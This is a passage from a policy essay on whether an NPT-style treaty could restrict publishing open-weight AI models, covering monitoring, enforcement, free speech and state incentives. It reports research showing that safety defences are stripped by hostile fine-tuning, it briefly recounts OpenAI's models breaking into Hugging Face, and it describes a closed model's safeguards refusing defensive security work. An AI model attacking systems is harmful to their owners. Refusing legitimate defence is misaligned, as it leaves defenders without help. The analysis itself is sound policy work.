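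The loss of privacy could be severe. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use such controls to monitor lawful work or shut down computing they dislike. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown, keep public logs for independent audit, make the rules expire unless renewed, and give civil society groups a formal role. These measures would limit abuse of shutdown powers, but a system that looked for forbidden models would still have to examine what innocent people run on their own machines.

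### Duties on cloud companies

Cloud companies could do some of the checking without new chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that they could act as trusted intermediaries under domestic regulation. Besides keeping their usual billing records, they could be required to confirm customers' identities and report unusually large computing jobs.

This would help against someone who rented a thousand chips to run 125 copies of a trillion-weight model. A customer running one copy would be much harder to notice, because one copy needs only eight chips and many lawful businesses rent that many. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, eight chips cost $16 an hour. To learn which model was running, the cloud company would have to inspect the customer's data, which might include medical records. Confidential Computing exists partly to prevent such inspection.

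Customers could also leave the cloud. Gomes notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where the cloud company can't monitor them. He supports his wider claim about displacement with a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that some staff evade workplace bans, but it is weak evidence of how many criminals would leave a monitored cloud. Even if most stayed, the monitoring would miss those who had taken the most care to hide.

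### Weights that resist tampering

Another approach is to try to make the published file safer. This doesn't directly reduce privacy, because nobody has to monitor what people run. A developer might train the model to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, or use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge.

So far these defences have failed against people determined to remove them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences, and found an effective attack on every one. Casper and colleagues report that developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers usually break them within a few hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers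 had deliberately removed the safeguards.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has done better in some tests, because the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that cut a model's knowledge of biological threats while using less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering didn't work when researchers applied it to gpt-oss.

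Filtering is least promising for cyber-attacks, because a model that knew too little to find a flaw would also be little help in fixing one.

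## Enforcing the treaty against states, companies and individuals

The NPT contains no penalties, so finding a breach achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Once the IAEA's board has reported a state to the UN Security Council, the Council can demand compliance, impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes the measure. Governments also act outside this procedure by imposing their own sanctions and occasionally by bombing.

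### North Korea and the limits of sanctions

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. Laboratory samples soon suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which merely urged North Korea to reconsider. American officials considered bombing the country's reactor but feared a war that would devastate South Korea.

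Bargaining achieved more. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors watched the site for eight years. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT. The board reported the country to the council again in February 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after the first nuclear test. Sanctions have since cut off most of North Korea's legal exports, but the country has tested five more devices. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked sanctions violations.

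### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the country the next morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Security Council authorised neither campaign. The board did not refer Iran to the council until September 2026, its first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

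The bombing did serious damage. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. But inspectors, who had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, have now lost track of the country's enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts the missing stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, plus about 8,600 kilograms at lower levels. The 60% material contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

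The IAEA does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that inspectors had planned to see it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. Since the first war, they have visited only the Bushehr power station, in September 2026, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

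La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Iran will not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war ends permanently. Iran also claims that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. The Business Times notes that military action followed the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings twice in 18 months. When the United States offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran objected that the reward could turn inspectors into spies. An AI agency would meet the same suspicion if it paid whistleblowers or if its reports might lead to the bombing of a data centre.

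In both countries, the IAEA supplied evidence that gave powerful governments a reason to act, but their fear of war and their alliances determined whether they did. It is hard to imagine any government bombing the United States or China over an AI model.

### When the breach is a published file

The first step, finding a violation, would be easy when a company publishes a forbidden model under its own name. Referral to the Security Council would be much less useful, since the leading developers are in the United States and China, which both have a veto. Sanctions could still cut a developer off from chips, customers and banks. Force or sabotage could stop a training run before the model was finished, but after publication could only delay the next model.

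Nuclear enforcement can sometimes reverse a breach. Libya handed over its centrifuges, and South Africa dismantled six bombs and let inspectors check its records. The release of a model's weights cannot be reversed in this way. The Security Council took five days to respond to North Korea's nuclear test, which was quick by its standards. In that time, a single server with a one-gigabit connection could send out 34 copies of Kimi K3, and every recipient could start sending more.

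So a penalty can only influence the next release. It deters a developer if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the developer suffers the penalty, F is what the penalty costs and G is the gain from publishing. Suppose that publishing is worth $50 million. If punishment is 90% likely, a penalty of $56 million is enough. If an employee leaks the weights anonymously and the chance of punishment is 5%, it would take $1 billion, which no employee could pay. Even a company that publishes openly may escape if its own government approves of the release.

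Enforcement would therefore have to happen mostly before publication, through licences, waiting periods, security rules and the power to stop a release. The NPT binds only states, but Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004 after the exposure of the Khan network, requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI treaty could oblige its members to pass similar laws.

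Those laws would have to target what Khawam calls "the right chokepoints", and the events of 2026 give some idea of where those are.

### Developers

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how fast a government can act while a model is still on its developer's servers. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. American law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic cut off every customer because it couldn't check each user's nationality.

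A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions and that none of this appeared in the Federal Register. The order worked because the models were closed, and it would have been almost useless if Anthropic had already published the weights.

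The order also had drawbacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals can lock a company's own engineers out of its best model. They also describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's release soon after, as responses to the order. This is only partly convincing, because Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, and the order could have changed only the release's timing and advertising. The order did give foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that nobody could switch off.

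Chinese developers must obey Chinese orders but not American ones. The export rules that Beijing proposed on 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to its control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that exporters had to start registering their exports immediately, before the rules were final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says that the thresholds for language models include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten.

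Chinese officials said the rules would not cover access to certain AI services through websites and apps. The American letter stopped foreigners from using a hosted model, while the Chinese draft would let them use one but might keep them from getting the weights. The draft is therefore closer to what a treaty on open-weight AI needs, although it is unclear when posting a file online would count as an export. The draft would also let China approve any release that suited it.

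Washington has considered punishing Chinese developers directly. Uren wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before selling them American-controlled goods. In September, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. That accusation could provide a reason for such a listing.

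A listing would make a developer's next model harder to build, but it would not by itself forbid Americans to download models the developer has already released. Financial sanctions could forbid Americans to deal with the company at all. But the main American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

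### Cloud companies

A government can use cloud companies to slow a developer before it publishes a model, as the November 2026 rule on rented chips tries to do. The legal basis is new. In the mid-2000s, the Commerce Department's lawyers thought the department had no power to license computing services located abroad, according to Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He considers the rule overdue but expects its success to depend on enforcement.

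The rule shows early signs of having an effect. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, by Feng, reports that Z.ai's next model was behind schedule by late November, and that one unnamed source blamed the rule for a possible delay into 2027. It also cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot, who said that losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the full effect will not be visible before then.

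Cloud companies also run published models for paying customers, and a government could order them to drop a forbidden one. This would reach many people. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of the use of top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different hosts, though its customers are mostly developers comparing models, so its figures don't describe all AI use. Those users do not need the weights on their own machines, and many would probably accept a replacement. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours focusing on the firms that provide access, and dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims. But a host in a country outside the treaty could keep offering the forbidden model.

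### Hosting sites

Governments could require Hugging Face and similar sites to remove a model on request, as American copyright law already does for pirated films. Removal would make the file harder for casual users to find, but if 5,000 people had already downloaded it and one in 500 posted it again, there would be ten new sources. Sites could instead refuse any very large model uploaded without proof of a licence, though a developer could still publish on its own website or through a file-sharing network.

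In 2001 an American appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting or linking to a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code was speech but allowed the restriction because of what the program did. Copies of the program remained easy to find elsewhere.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program North Korean hackers had used to hide the origin of cryptocurrency payments. The code-sharing site GitHub took down the source code, then restored it weeks later after the Treasury explained that Americans could lawfully copy and discuss it. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could change or control, because they were not anyone's property. That ruling concerned one sanctions law, but a developer could make the same argument about model weights it has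 given away.

MacCarthy's proposal to ban models that fail a safety review faces the same difficulty. In Tech Policy Press he quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread across the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is right that a ban would not stop criminals, but it would still penalise developers, who get their income and reputation from legitimate companies. An article in Just Security predicts that controls on open models will be porous and favours choosing how to release each model according to its risk.

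### Users

Governments can most easily bind their own offices. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and tools built on them, from their systems. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department made the order public only on 19 October and that the order does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

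The department's reasons were mostly about privacy. It feared that DeepSeek would store officials' questions in China, which is a risk with the company's online service but not with weights running on an agency's own server. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that the department also warned that the models might contain malware or other flaws. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that private individuals may still download and run DeepSeek. The order is therefore a purchasing rule and provides little evidence about whether a ban on possession would work.

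Such a ban would have to threaten ordinary people with severe penalties, because few violators would ever be caught and lighter penalties would not deter anyone. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, which Congress did not pass. Critics pointed out that under his bill, downloading DeepSeek might have carried a prison sentence of up to 20 years. Such penalties would fall mainly on people who had done no harm. Laws against hacking and weapons-making already punish harmful use without requiring the police to search for files, but they come too late to prevent a single catastrophic attack, which worries the treaty's supporters most.

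### Free speech and the encryption controls

In the United States, a requirement to get a licence before publishing weights would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A treaty wouldn't remove this problem, because under American law a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

The closest precedent concerns encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse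 a licence and faced no firm deadline, and that courts could not review their decisions.

That ruling never became a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they decided. Later that year a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open how much regulation the government could justify.

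Weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can read a hundred billion numbers the way a programmer reads code to learn how a program works. A government could argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a text, and a developer could reply that researchers study weights and exchange ideas by sharing them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Judging by the 1999 ruling, these would include precise standards, a short deadline and quick access to a court. The private letter to Anthropic had none of the openness such a system would need.

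American courts have occasionally blocked publication on security grounds. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The leak did little to spread nuclear weapons because readers still had no plutonium or enriched uranium. People who obtained leaked model weights would face no such obstacle.

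The encryption controls had mixed results, and they failed to stop the software from spreading abroad. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

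Companies could not ignore the rules so easily, and many sold a weaker version abroad with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them on about 120 computers. The controls therefore delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years while leaving it available to anyone who looked for it. They also did damage that lasted until at least 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using the old, weak keys.

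AI controls could go wrong in the same way if they kept a model from hospitals and software companies while criminals used copies from elsewhere. But the treaty has an advantage over encryption controls, because governments have more to control before an AI model is published, and for longer. A few good programmers anywhere could write a strong encryption program, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips and a large company.

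### The reward for cheating

Stricter limits can make cheating more attractive, as nuclear strategists noticed when they studied disarmament. Twenty hidden missiles hardly matter between rivals with 1,000 each, but they could decide a war if both sides have promised to have none. Similarly, a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP gives a cheater little advantage when others use 10²⁷. If a treaty holds everyone else to 10²⁵, the same run is ten times the size of the largest lawful one, so G rises in the deterrence formula. A low limit can also reduce p, because small training runs are harder to detect.

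This objection is strongest against a limit on training. It is weaker against a limit that applies only to publishing, because someone who cheats by publishing gives the advantage away to everyone, and companies can still sell access to closed models that are just as good. Cheating would still be rewarded, since the only developer offering strong weights would attract every customer who wanted to run a model independently. The marketing that followed the June order suggests that developers understand this.

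Supporters can answer that a treaty meant to buy time does not have to last forever or stop every breach. A simple calculation shows when this holds. If n developers are able to publish a dangerous model, and each has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year, the chance that none does so in T years is

(1 − q)ⁿᵀ

The values of q in the table are invented. The first row represents a world without a treaty, and n = 6 is the number of major open-weight developers that AI Central counted.

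| Developers (n) | Yearly chance each publishes (q) | No release in 1 year | No release in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 6 | 5% | 74% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 36% | 5% |

With six developers, a treaty that cut each one's chance of publishing from 50% to 5% would probably delay publication by a year and might delay it by three. With 20 developers, it would probably fail within the first year. The number of capable developers therefore matters as much as their compliance, and that number will grow as training becomes cheaper.

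A breach need not end the treaty. No other state has followed North Korea out of the NPT, and members of an AI treaty could keep restricting stronger models after one became public. But anyone could copy a public model, unlike North Korea's bomb, so every member would face the same new danger at once. Members could agree in advance to share closed models that find software flaws, along with fixes for those flaws, as soon as a breach occurred. In 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made a comparable promise to seek immediate Security Council help for any non-nuclear NPT member facing a nuclear attack.

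## Whether states would accept the bargain

States choose whether to join a treaty, and under Article X of the NPT they can also leave. A treaty therefore lasts only while its members think they are better off inside it. In 1968 most states could promise not to make nuclear weapons without giving up anything they had. They would give up more by accepting a limit on publishing weights, because governments, companies and universities around the world already use open-weight models and expect better ones.

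### What each side gained from the NPT

The nuclear-weapon states got a good deal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They kept their weapons, faced fewer new rivals and gave up little more than the freedom to pass bombs to their allies. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted this enough to put forward identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, even though they were backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

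For the other members, the main benefit was that their neighbours also agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil both built enrichment plants in secret under military rule. Neither wanted to pay for a bomb if the other would do without one, so in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's sites. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Under Article IV, members could also expect help with reactors, cancer treatment and crop research. Many also had American protection, though the treaty does not mention it.

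### The charge that the NPT is a cartel

Critics see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel of five states that declared only their own nuclear weapons legal. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid".

Two other decisions gave the critics more evidence. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so the non-nuclear states could have made its renewal depend on disarmament. They lost that leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for new promises of disarmament. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India had stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons, yet it could now buy reactors and fuel much as members did.

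The nuclear powers have still given up more than the charge implies. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. By January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. BASIC, a British think tank, says this leaves a significant gap in the arms control that supports the NPT's disarmament bargain.

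That spring the NPT's members held a Review Conference in New York, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the 2022 document over its war in Ukraine. In 2015 the United States had objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

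The main dispute at the 2026 review conference was about Iran, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the text rather than force a public confrontation. He then proposed a smaller agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

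The drafts give the cartel charge some support, although disarmament was not the main cause of the breakdown. Despite their other quarrels, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. An earlier draft called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, while the last called only for "constructive dialogue". IDSA's *The 11th NPT Review Conference (2026) Was Doomed to Fail*, an Indian analysis, calls failure more or less inevitable when the nuclear powers cannot agree on how to fulfil the treaty's promise. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the news agency IPS that it was "simply wrong" for the nuclear powers to assume that other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

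The NPT remains in force, so a bargain that many members consider unfair can last a long time. But governments that have waited more than 50 years for disarmament would probably want firmer promises in an AI treaty. To address this, the treaty could lapse every five years unless its members renewed it. States without frontier models would then keep the leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, and the technical limits would need regular revision anyway.

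### What states would lose with open models

Competition is one of the main arguments for openness. Several companies can host the same open-weight model and undercut one another, whereas customers of a closed model pay what its developer charges. In July 2026 Alex Karp, head of the American data company Palantir, complained that pricing by the token had "gone completely wrong", according to AI Central's article *Cui Bono*. Palantir was then developing open-weight products with Nvidia, so Karp had a competing product to sell, but many other customers shared his complaint.

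Researchers also benefit from open models, because outsiders can prompt a closed model but cannot examine or alter its weights unless the developer lets them. Even some of the best evidence against open models depends on access to weights. The researchers who found a successful attack on the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested needed the model files to do so.

Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, explains in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* that this failed because the model's safeguards could not identify the work as defensive. The company then used GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and contained the attack "very quickly".

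This is a single case, and it comes from a company whose business is hosting open models. Anthropic could avoid the problem by giving a less restricted model to security teams whose identity it had checked, but a company under attack may not have gone through those checks. GLM-5.2 was useful because of its hacking skills, so a treaty that banned its successors for those skills would take a tool away from defenders as well as criminals.

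For many governments, national independence may matter most. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5 for more than two weeks. No government can cut off access to a model running on a hospital's own server in this way. But a country that relies on published weights still needs someone to publish newer ones. Rakuten, for example, can keep the DeepSeek model it built on but depends on DeepSeek to release a better one.

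### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

American companies made many of these arguments in an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on 24 July 2026. The Trump administration was then considering sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of copying American models. The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and more than 270 within two weeks.

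The letter's signatories warned against "premature restrictions on open models", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). According to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), they accepted that open weights carry distinct risks but called prohibition the wrong response. They wanted the government to widen access to computing and invest in shared datasets and tests instead.

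Their main safety argument is that closed models can also be misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since closed models carried it out. But OpenAI could act against its own agents, whereas no developer can stop copies of a published model from running elsewhere.

Many signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not.

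Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Cui Bono* points out that these proposals suit Anthropic's business, although the tests would also apply to Anthropic.

The disagreement is mostly about what should happen when an open-weight model fails its tests. In June, Amodei had asked for a regulator that could block releases. A model that failed would stay private, and as open models gain dangerous skills, the rule could end up keeping the best of them private. So Amodei can truthfully deny seeking a ban on open weights, but the signatories have reason to fear that his policy would lead to something close to one.

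### What a treaty could offer in return

Other states would lose less than it first appears, because models already published and new models below the limit would stay open. A ministry that translates documents, for example, does not need the strongest model. For uses that do need one, the leading states could offer closed models, computing power and safety tools.

| What people do with open weights | What a treaty could offer instead | What they would lose |
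|---|---|---|
| Use a capable model cheaply | Subsidised access to closed models | Protection against a cut-off |
| Adapt a model to a local language | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Possession of the altered model |
| Process secret or medical records | A closed model in a data centre inside the country | The ability to work on their own machines |
| Study how a model works | A sandbox for approved researchers | Freedom to choose experiments and repeat them later |
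| Investigate a cyber-attack | Less restricted closed models for verified defenders | Immediate use without approval |

The risk of a cut-off is the hardest problem to solve. Countries that buy nuclear fuel have the same worry, so in 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve in Kazakhstan that can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for states whose normal supply fails. An AI agency could run a strong closed model in several countries, so no single government could switch it off. With 10,000 chips, it could run 1,250 copies of a trillion-weight model, each on eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $175 million a year, which a group of rich states could afford. But some company would have to give the weights of one of its best models to an agency outside its control, and spies would try to steal them.

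Generous access could also backfire, as it did when Canada supplied India with a reactor that India used to make plutonium for a nuclear test. A state with cheap and plentiful access to a closed model could improve its own model by training it on the closed model's answers. The agency could limit and monitor each member's queries, but this would make the offer less attractive.

Governments' offers in 2026 were far smaller. China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If it divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, each would get about seven a year. President Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin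 but offers few results* (2026) reports. If he enforces this, the United States will lose one of the simplest ways to share computing power.

### Why one outsider matters more than in the nuclear case

Suppose 20 states could build a nuclear bomb, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. On average, one state builds a bomb that year. Its neighbours are in more danger, but most other countries are about as safe as before.

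Now suppose that 20 developers could publish a dangerous model, each with the same 95% chance of refraining. The average number of publishers is again one, but one publisher can supply everyone. The treaty therefore succeeds only if all 20 refrain, and the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, as in the earlier table.

This changes what the treaty is worth to a state. Let R be the value to it of complete restraint by everyone else, s the fraction of that value it can expect in practice, B the benefits that members receive, and L the loss from accepting the treaty's limits. The state is better off with the treaty if

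s × R + B > L

In the nuclear example s is about 0.95, so if members received no other benefits, complete restraint would have to be worth 1.05 times the loss. In the AI example s is 0.36, and complete restraint would have to be worth 2.8 times the loss. An AI treaty would therefore need to offer larger benefits than Article IV does. It would also have to reserve them for members, as the Secure Chips Agreement does with chips, because a state can benefit from other countries' restraint without joining.

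The figure of 36% assumes that developers decide independently, which is unrealistic because Chinese developers all have to obey Beijing. If one government decided for 12 of the 20 developers, again with a 95% chance of refraining, and the other eight decided separately, the chance that nobody published would be 0.95⁹, or 63%. If two governments decided for all 20, the chance would be 90%.

Developers can also influence one another in the opposite direction. The more of them refrain from publishing strong weights, the more customers a lone publisher could win. In the extreme case, exactly one developer would publish each year, so the chance that none published would be zero even though each still had a 95% chance of refraining.

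Some developers would also be less reliable than others. If 19 developers each had a 95% chance of not publishing and one had a 50% chance, the chance that nobody published would fall to 19%, assuming they decided independently. Negotiators would therefore gain more from winning over the least willing developer, or its government, than from making the reliable ones slightly more reliable.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

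Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, which attract foreign users and make other countries less dependent on American services. President Xi Jinping has also built diplomacy around sharing AI. At a summit in South Korea in 2025, he called for a world organisation that would make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States was then rejecting efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

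Twenty-nine countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and China Economic Review also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. At a conference, Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

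Xinhua, a state news agency, had every reason to make the organisation sound important, but its reports mention no limits on models, no inspections and no penalties. From these accounts, the organisation resembles the IAEA in its role of promoting nuclear energy, but lacks its inspection powers. It could still be a useful place to negotiate benefits, since many of its members have no frontier models.

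The export controls that Beijing drafted in October, however, could keep the weights of the largest Chinese models in the country. China may favour openness while it is catching up, then restrict its models as they become more valuable. If so, it might accept a treaty that let its own officials decide on each release, but it would probably resist one that gave foreigners a veto.

### American policy and Pax Silica

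American policy on open models is also inconsistent, and seems to depend on whether the models spread American or Chinese technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights, and in August 2026 officials exempted open models from the new reviews for now. But the administration has also considered punishing Chinese developers. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

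In September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That lead is much longer than the few months measured between the two countries' best public models, though unreleased American models may be further ahead. A president who believes in a long lead has little reason to accept a limit on training. A limit on publishing would restrict the United States less, because its leading companies mostly sell closed models.

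The administration has meanwhile been organising a group of friendly suppliers through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to protect supplies of chips, minerals and energy. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

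According to the Epoch Times reporter Sean Tseng, the declaration's signatories promise to protect the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need from theft or acquisition by "hostile actors". They will also help enforce one another's rules, and they plan five working groups, including one on AI security. The declaration does not name China, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected the next day to "exclusive groupings".

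Pax Silica is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group than to the NPT. Its members coordinate what they keep from outsiders, but Tseng describes no terms under which an outsider could gain access by accepting limits. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, are not on the list of signatories. India signed, although it has always rejected the NPT as discriminatory.

None of the founders that Xinhua and China Economic Review list for China's organisation has signed the declaration. If these two groups become rival blocs, a treaty will need support from both. The NPT had that kind of support from the start because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote it together.

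### What the United States and China have agreed

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, but warned that their interests "will not always coincide".

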